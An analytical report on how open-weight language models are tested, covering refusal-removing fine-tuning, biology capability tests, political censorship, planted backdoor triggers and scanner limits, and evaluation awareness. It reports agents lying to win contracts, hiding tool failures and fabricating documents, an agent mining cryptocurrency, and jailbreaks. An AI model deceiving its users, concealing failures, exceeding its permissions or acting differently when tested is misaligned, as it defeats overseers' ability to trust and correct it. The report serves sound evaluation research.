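Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do once its refusals were removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The team then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and another to do as well as possible at hacking using a computer.

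OpenAI's team assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. Before the training, the model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. Afterwards it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

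The team compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or hacking.

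The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

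Wallace and colleagues also ran the biology tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was clearly better than all three on one test, a set of troubleshooting questions. On each of the other three tests, at least one Chinese model came close. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than R1-0528 with a browser.

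These comparisons put an altered American model against unaltered Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted to find out whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger, and the choice was cautious because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, the same results give only a minimum estimate of how dangerous R1 or Kimi K2 could be in the worst case.

OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. SecureBio's outside tests are a partial check on this. The training may have fallen short of the worst case, since the team used fairly small specialist datasets and simple tools. Attackers with more money could collect more data, and better methods could later be used on the same weights.

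### Whether outsiders have repeated it

In 2025, OpenAI published an attempt to remove the safeguards from its own open-weight model, though Hadley wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had done this. His complaint applies better to Chinese developers. DeepSeek's new risk policy, for example, does not require the company to try removing its models' safeguards.

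Outsiders have done the easier part of this work on Chinese models, as in the experiments on Kimi K2. It is unclear whether any outsider has done the harder part, which is to use substantial funding and expertise to train a Chinese or Mistral model to do harmful tasks, and then measure the result. CAISI, UK AISI and Reflection AI all tested the Chinese models without first training them this way.

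Anyone with the weights could attempt the experiment, but few testers have the large computing budget and biology specialists it requires. They would also have to keep the resulting dangerous model secure. OpenAI did not release its altered versions. A government institute is probably best placed to do this work, and it might have good reasons to keep the results secret.

### Testing biological knowledge

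Testers can check a model's hacking attempt by running it on a computer, but nobody can responsibly check a model's advice on biological weapons by following it. Testers therefore measure related skills, most of which are also useful in ordinary research.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work, such as working out why an experiment failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no incorrect ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

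This strict scoring makes everyone's results look low and small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has seven statements, and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Their chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8^7, or 21%. That chance rises to 38% if they judge each statement correctly 87% of the time, and to 52% at 91%.

The first of those totals is close to the experts' score, and the second is close to the score reported for DeepSeek's R1. R1 got 38.6% on the text-only questions and humans averaged 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Red Lines* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The human figure is consistent with the expert score of 21.1% that Reflection AI gives for the text-only questions of a newer version. R1's 16-point lead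 is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on a test of about 100 questions is roughly 9 points either way.

A written test cannot support CNAS's stronger conclusion that R1 can troubleshoot experiments and analyse pathogens better than trained virologists. Under the assumptions above, R1 would judge 87 statements in 100 correctly and the experts 80, and much of a virologist's skill is in handling the material.

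In 2026, Reflection AI ran the newer version of the VCT and three other SecureBio tests on 13 open-weight models. Eight were Chinese and none was from Mistral. The table shows the best Chinese result on each test. The expert figures, given for comparison, were reported by SecureBio or Reflection AI. On some tests, the experts answered only questions in their own field.

| Test | Subject | Text-only questions | Expert reference | Best Chinese model |
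|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | virology methods | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2, 60.7% |

Reflection AI did not remove any model's refusals, but doing so would probably have changed these scores little. The questions look like ordinary laboratory problems, and Beam refused only 4.9% of the time on the one test in the table where Reflection AI counted refusals, which was the second-highest rate. Removing refusals would matter more for openly dangerous requests, although none of the Chinese models refused more than 35.9% of those in another Reflection AI test.

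Reflection AI also gave the models tools and asked them to do design work on a computer. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt to design DNA fragments that could be joined together. In a harder task, the models tried to get DNA sequences past the screening that companies use to spot dangerous orders. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2%. Each task used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

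A developer releasing an open-weight model has an interest in showing that rival models are already capable, because its own model then adds less danger. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because rival models were already capable. But other testers also found Chinese models strong in biology. SaferAI, a non-profit, placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone", the middle of three risk levels, for biology and chemistry.

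Wallace and colleagues point out that comparing each release with its rivals can miss a gradual rise to a dangerous level, because each release may add only a little. Reported VCT scores rose from 38.6% for R1 to 56.4% for GLM-5.2 in 17 months, though on different versions of the test. A developer that compared its model only with the best existing one could have called every step along the way small.

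### Why CAISI did not grade accuracy

Unlike all of these tests, CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 does not measure accuracy. CAISI does not explain why, but the test is part of its assessment of safeguards, and a safeguard has failed if the model complies with a harmful request, even if its answer contains mistakes.

Grading answers for accuracy would also be difficult and risky. The testers would need specialists to write correct answers to dangerous questions, and the answer key would itself be dangerous. When Reflection AI commissioned a marking scheme for plans to reconstruct a virus, the experts left out several important steps so that the scheme would be safer if it leaked. Some answers may also be impossible to confirm without laboratory work.

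CAISI's test does not check whether GLM-5.2's detailed answers are accurate, so it cannot show whether they would help an attacker or waste their time. The VCT checks accuracy but leaves out the most dangerous questions. GLM-5.2 did well on the VCT and answered many of CAISI's sensitive questions. These two results together are more worrying than either alone.

### Trials with novices

An "uplift" trial measures how much a model helps people, which the model's test score does not show. Similar people do the same task, some with AI and some without. Only the difference between the groups' results counts as uplift, because people can also learn a lot from books and websites.

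Zhang and colleagues ran such a trial on a computer, with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, so most participants with AI could have done better. The models the paper names, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are closed. Even so, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

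Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the services' safety filters off, while the other had only the internet.

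In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

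The trial does not show that AI gave no help, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The main comparison is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from models of mid-2025, but later models may make fewer mistakes.

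Neither trial shows what an open-weight model adds. CNAS complained in June 2026 that the most rigorous research on AI and biological weapons had left out Chinese models. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 did not fill this gap, because NIST and UK AISI concentrated on hacking.

The newest trial, whose results Reflection AI published in November 2026, used open-weight models. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

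The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only two of the ten people using Kimi K3 produced a plan that scored any points, so the true share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 55.6%. The trial also compared one model with another and had no group that used only the internet, so it cannot show how much either model helped beyond what people could find for themselves. A single high score might reflect an unusually able participant, or it might mean that Kimi K3 helps a few novices a great deal and most not at all. The second possibility matters far more than the average score because the risk depends on rare individuals.

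Reflection AI also tested the models with their refusals in place, so Beam's low scores may come partly from its refusals, which an attacker with the weights could remove. A more informative trial would give one group an open-weight model without refusals and another group only the internet, with enough people in each to measure a rare success. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

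### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to keep the model from learning much about dangerous subjects by filtering documents on them out of the training data. Outsiders can't do this, because it has to happen before the model is trained.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker then has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model. Defences that try to protect the refusals themselves have been less convincing. Hadley cites a May 2026 paper in which Kuo, Yadav and Smith found that defences against harmful retraining were vulnerable to simple attacks.

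Filtering does not stop every attacker either. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that in language models it sometimes withstands some retraining by an attacker. How much retraining it withstands depends on how much relevant text the attacker can collect and how much training they can pay for. The paper also warns that researchers had not fully tested whether filtering survives retraining in biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences.

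The gpt-oss study suggests that training a model on less biology is not enough to limit its ability in biology. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, the team removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well in biology. A model can presumably learn a fact from half as many documents, so a filter has to remove nearly all the sources of a fact to keep the model from learning it.

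A model trained on filtered data can also look up what it does not know. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the altered gpt-oss's gains in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. Filtering training data does not remove information from the web, but an attacker who relies on the web has to find reliable sources, and a model with little background knowledge may misread them.

Developers use the word "filtering" to mean different things. Reflection AI lists data filtering among Beam's safety measures, but the filters it describes in detail removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content. It says filters designed for individual harms will come later. Beam scored 61% on the test of work with dangerous pathogens, the highest of the 13 models. Moonshot's filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, targeted a specific danger, hacking.

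Outsiders who have only a model's weights can test whether the developer's filtering of training data worked, even though they cannot inspect what the developer removed. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the tester failed to bring it out. Retraining the model helps distinguish between these explanations. If a small amount of training on related material restores the ability, the model probably already had the knowledge. If the tester has to teach the subject almost from the beginning, the filtering has made misuse harder, and the amount of training needed is a rough measure of how much harder.

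## Searches for political slant, hidden triggers and deceptive behaviour

Some harmful behaviour appears without anyone asking for it, so testers may not know what to ask for, as they do when they measure hacking skill or knowledge of viruses. A model may follow a government's line in an ordinary answer, write worse code for some customers than for others, or report that it finished a task it had failed.

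### How CAISI measured political slant

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST. When CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December, it explained that it asks a model politically sensitive questions and checks the answers for the party's talking points. The score is the average percentage of talking points that the answers agree with, so an answer that repeats one of five talking points scores 20%.

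The percentages behind the fourfold gap are small. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for repeating talking points, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. That is about twice the American rate in English and four to six times the rate in Chinese. An average of 12% could come from a few answers that recite the whole party line or from many that repeat a little of it.

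American officials had to decide which narratives counted as inaccurate. By July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were testing Chinese models with a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). NIST says other federal agencies helped CAISI build some of its private benchmarks, so those benchmarks may share questions with the standard set.

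Academic researchers who chose their questions differently also found a large gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, 60%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

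### Censorship in the weights and in the service

Someone who downloads a model gets any censorship trained into its weights, but not the developer's filters. Testers can tell the two apart by running the weights on their own computers without any added filters.

DeepSeek suppresses sensitive content both with filters and in the model itself. In its official app, filters check questions and answers and can cut off or overwrite a reply on a sensitive subject, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 about 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API. Sometimes the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", apparently from a filter. In other cases the model's written reasoning contained sensitive facts that were missing from its final answer.

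Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the censorship persists when R1 runs privately. They first had to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese subjects, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves. Testing only R1 on those prompts would therefore have counted many normal safety refusals as censorship. To avoid this, they discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the remaining ones that R1 censored.

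This left about 10,030 English prompts. In 97.3% of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock positive answer about China. It openly refused in only 2.7%, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. The team selected these prompts because R1 censored its answers to them, so their number does not measure how often R1 censors its answers overall.

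It is less clear how firmly the censorship is fixed in the weights. Naseh and colleagues bypassed it with a jailbreak in about 98% of cases, and other groups have retrained R1 to answer questions it used to refuse. Early in 2025, a writer for the Internet Governance Project got R1 to call Xi Jinping a dictator without advanced jailbreaking (*DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator*, 2025). But *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. The agency studied how models shape opinion as well as what they block. That may explain the difference, because a slanted answer is harder to spot and train away than a refusal.

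### The effect of language and subject

Most tests for political slant in Chinese models use questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of four Chinese models that used the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When the tester asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer soon turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. The subject of the question mattered more than the country. Questions about food and geography got normal answers for every country except Taiwan, while questions about human rights or political opposition often produced official Chinese rhetoric.

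The language of the question also made a large difference for most of the models. Each row of the table compares one model with itself, and different testers used different scoring scales.

| Test | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's first test, reported by TechRepublic, talking points repeated | DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| CAISI, talking points repeated, larger question set | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% |
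| CEIAS, answers on the ten most affected subjects that turn to China | Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| same | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| same | GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| same | Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

A tester who worked only in English would find almost no problems with GLM-5. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to grade the answers. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter user might see, and a downloaded copy could behave differently.

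NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, found that five Chinese chatbots repeated pro-Beijing falsehoods 40% of the time in English and behaved nearly the same way in Mandarin. It tested only ten claims, all spread by pro-China or state media in 2025, so the result may not apply to broader political questions.

### Where the slant comes from

A slanted answer does not show that anyone trained the model to give it. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers found Chinese state media in a public collection of training text. After they trained Meta's Llama 2 further on just 6,400 pieces of state-scripted news, its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. The American models Claude Opus and GPT-4o show signs of the same influence.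 When the researchers asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

Pan and Xu tried to separate this effect from deliberate censorship. If training text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the time. These results fit the view that companies restrict their models to comply with the law, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot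 prove it.

American developers' models also restrict political speech. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, for material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so a developer can avoid this behaviour.

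Comparing too few models can make a fault seem specific to Chinese models when others share it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested DeepSeek-V3 on more than 400 international crises. Its *Hawkish AI?* warns that DeepSeek shares a tendency to recommend escalation with "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2", but the results also place Google's Gemini and the smallest Llama model in the same group. The broadest comparison in this section, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The models' sympathies differed by the region they came from, and American models also differed significantly from one another.

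### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics. The security firm CrowdStrike tested this on R1's downloaded weights, without any outside filters. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, such as handling a database or processing a payment. The testers added a few words of irrelevant detail to the instructions, such as that the code was for a financial institution or that the customer was based in Tibet. They ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of added words, including none, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

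Without trigger words, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

A single combination produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 programs, and each program were an independent trial, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, chance would produce three or four such gaps. The Tibet figure alone is fairly weak evidence. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the words that had an effect were on topics sensitive to the Chinese authorities,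 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even larger effects.

An AI model graded the programs. A human expert checked 85 of its grades and found that the model identified flawed code correctly 91% of the time. Random grading errors are unlikely to explain the result, because they would tend to hide a real difference between two sets of programs. The grader could have created a difference only if the political words affected its grades.

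CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the flaws could be an unintended result of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, which may then have made its code worse.

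Two further comparisons would help test this explanation. CrowdStrike also tried the words "run by the Islamic State" but does not give the result. If they had a similar effect, R1 might write worse code for any disreputable customer, whatever Beijing's view of them. Researchers could also repeat the test on versions of R1 that others have retrained to answer political questions. If CrowdStrike is right, the effect should shrink or disappear.

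R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike used the bare weights, so a filter cannot have caused these refusals.

### Why planted triggers are harder to find

CrowdStrike knew which subjects to test, since anyone could list those that Beijing considers sensitive. But someone who plants a trigger deliberately can choose a word that nobody would guess. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

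Suppose one prompt in a million sets off the hidden behaviour, and a tester sends prompts at random. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which reaches 95% at about three million prompts. With as many prompts as CrowdStrike sent, the chance is 3%. A careful attacker could make the trigger much rarer. If it is a single sequence of ten letters, out of about 141 trillion possible, a tester who tries sequences at random needs about 420 trillion attempts for the same 95% chance.

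The tester also has to detect the trigger's effect. A model that suddenly prints threats is easy to spot, but one flawed program is weak evidence of a trigger when 19% of programs are flawed without one. If a trigger raises that share to 27.2%, a tester who already knows the trigger needs about 410 programs with it and 410 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. A tester who tries millions of possible triggers once each would learn almost nothing about an effect of this size.

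When a model's weights are open, testers have better ways to find a hidden trigger than guessing. They can prompt the model to reproduce text from its training and look for the examples that planted the trigger, if the model memorised them. They can look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. They can also pick a harmful output and have a program search for the input most likely to produce it, but they need to know which output to look for.

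A scanner built on such methods is useful only if it rarely raises false alarms. If ten of 10,000 models on a sharing site contained a planted trigger, a scanner that caught 90% of those ten and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean models would flag nine dangerous models and about 200 clean ones. A flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of being dangerous, and someone would have to investigate every flagged model to find the nine. A clean result would lower the chance that a model contained a trigger from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

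A scanner's low error rates in tests may not hold in a real attack. To measure these rates, researchers need models known to contain a trigger, which they usually have to plant themselves. A developer who planted a trigger in a much larger model could run the same scanner before release and change the trigger until the scanner missed it.

### Deception by agents

In *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, published by Reuters in September 2026, Baptista and Chen (2026) reviewed evidence on agents that use Chinese models. They examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described behaviour such as deception, self-copying or pushing against limits. They found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. The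 review shows that these behaviours occur, but a search for studies that describe them cannot show how common they are.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents lie to win business. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. Each agent had accurate information about its own abilities and a single goal, to be selected. GPT-4o played the customer. It also served as an auditor, with access to the facts, and counted false claims.

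When given no instruction about honesty, agents using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and agents using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Reuters quoted these three figures and added that American models produced similar results. The American figures were 94% for GPT-5, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for Grok-4. With 50 scenarios, the widest gap, between DeepSeek and GPT-5, is only five sessions and could easily be chance. The experiment gives no reason to think that Chinese models lie more than American ones.

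The agents then reviewed an earlier session and rewrote their own instructions before bidding again. Reuters reports that deception by the Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This probably refers to the share of an agent's statements that were deceptive, which started much lower than the share of sessions with a false claim. It cannot refer to the share of sessions, because 84% can rise by at most 16 points. In the version that openly allowed deception, Qwen's share of contracts won rose from 12% to 56% after one review.

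Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents that had no obvious reason to exaggerate, unlike an agent whose only goal is to win a bid. They set 200 ordinary tasks, such as answering a question from a file, and then broke the tool for opening files or sent the agent to download a document that did not exist. They counted an agent as deceptive if its report implied success when the record of its actions showed failure. They counted an agent as honest if it guessed the answer and admitted it.

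When the file would not open, Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of the 11 models, at 27.5%. If the 200 tasks were split evenly among the study's five types, these rates would be 39 and 11 cases out of 40. In another type of task, a readable file with a similar name was placed next to the unreadable one. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without disclosing it 90% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rarely did. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and presented it as the original.

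These results are hard to dismiss as an American attack on Chinese models, because most of the team worked at Chinese institutions, including Alibaba. But the results may not show deception in the ordinary sense. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence that told the agent how to report a failure cut this rate about tenfold. None of the nine standard agent prompts in the study had included such an instruction. The agents were probably not trying to deceive anyone, since such a small change made them more honest.

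Guo and colleagues had less success with changes to the prompt, which reduced the behaviour only slightly. They found that strict answer formats made it much more common. An agent that must choose A, B, C or D cannot report that a file would not open, so the two studies may describe the same problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents made up answers most often, up to 38% of the time, when a tool returned partial data, and tended to report the failure when the tool rejected the request outright. The kind of fault made more difference than the choice of model. Differences between models in such tests therefore mean little unless every model met the same faults under the same instructions.

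Cases outside these experiments are fewer but more worrying. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2026 an Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in its training system had tried to fake requests from users. Outsiders with only the finished weights could not have seen these attempts. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that other incidents in China might not have become public.

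Testers can also miss misconduct if they check only the final answer. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by breaking explicit rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. But a model may detect a test from signs such as an implausible company name, an unusually easy chance to misbehave or a question from its training data. If it then behaves better, the bad behaviour appears only when those signs are absent, which is the reverse of a hidden trigger.

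The effect on a result can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) × b.

If the model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but behaves well in the 80% of tests it recognises, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind only makes the wrong figure more precise.

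Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. An agent in a simulated auction may treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed, so the 84 to 94% rates in the bidding study might not carry over to real contracts. The tests by Guo and colleagues are harder to recognise because broken tools and missing files are everyday events. Even if R1 recognised CrowdStrike's coding tasks as a test, nothing in them revealed that the testers were comparing customers in Tibet with customers elsewhere.

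Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a possible test, but a model may detect one without mentioning it. If the weights are open, testers can also look for signs of detection in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

### The House committee's warning

In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's study is good public evidence for this. A standard coding test does not mention Tibet, so it would have measured only R1's baseline of 19%.

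The committee also pointed out that people can adapt and rename a model, and that the new version may keep the original's behaviour without users being told where it came from. One of CrowdStrike's results fits this concern, because the smaller model that often showed stronger effects than R1 was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A company that knew it only as a Llama model would have had no reason to test it with words that are sensitive in China.

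The public evidence does not go much further. None of the tests described above found a trigger that a Chinese developer had planted, and CrowdStrike itself attributed the insecure code to an accident of training. The committee also received classified briefings and added a classified annex to its report, so it may have stronger evidence that the public cannot judge.

Ordinary evaluations can miss the same kinds of behaviour in American models. A benchmark score would not have revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers about some leaders and refused to write them about others. Closed models are harder to examine because outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the weights or the filters.

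CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, rather than rely on general benchmarks alone. A company could run its normal tasks with and without its name, location and customers in the instructions. It would need several hundred programs from each version to detect an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet.

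## Evidence from use: service audits, adoption and incidents

Even when a company tests a model on its own work, as CrowdStrike recommends, someone has to decide what to look for. Watching models in use can reveal problems that no tester thought of. It can also show what happens when models are used in attacks on real victims with real defences, which the simulated networks in hacking tests lack.

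### Audits of DeepSeek's service

The cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's service in January 2025, when R1 had just made the developer famous. Wiz found about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and checked what kinds of connection they accepted. Within minutes it reached a database that anyone could open and control without a password. The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Wiz looked at the contents but did not run more intrusive queries. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

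There was no clear sign that anyone had misused the data. But CPO Magazine pointed out that standard scanning was enough to find the database, so others may have found it before Wiz did.

Testers can audit an app by installing it on a phone they control and recording what it sends. In February 2025, the mobile security firm NowSecure reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some registration and device data without encryption, which could let someone on the same network read it.

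Data protection authorities can also demand answers from a company. Italy's authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them, found the reply insufficient, and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's authority found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. An outsider who records an app's traffic can see where the app first sends data, but usually not what the company does with it afterwards.

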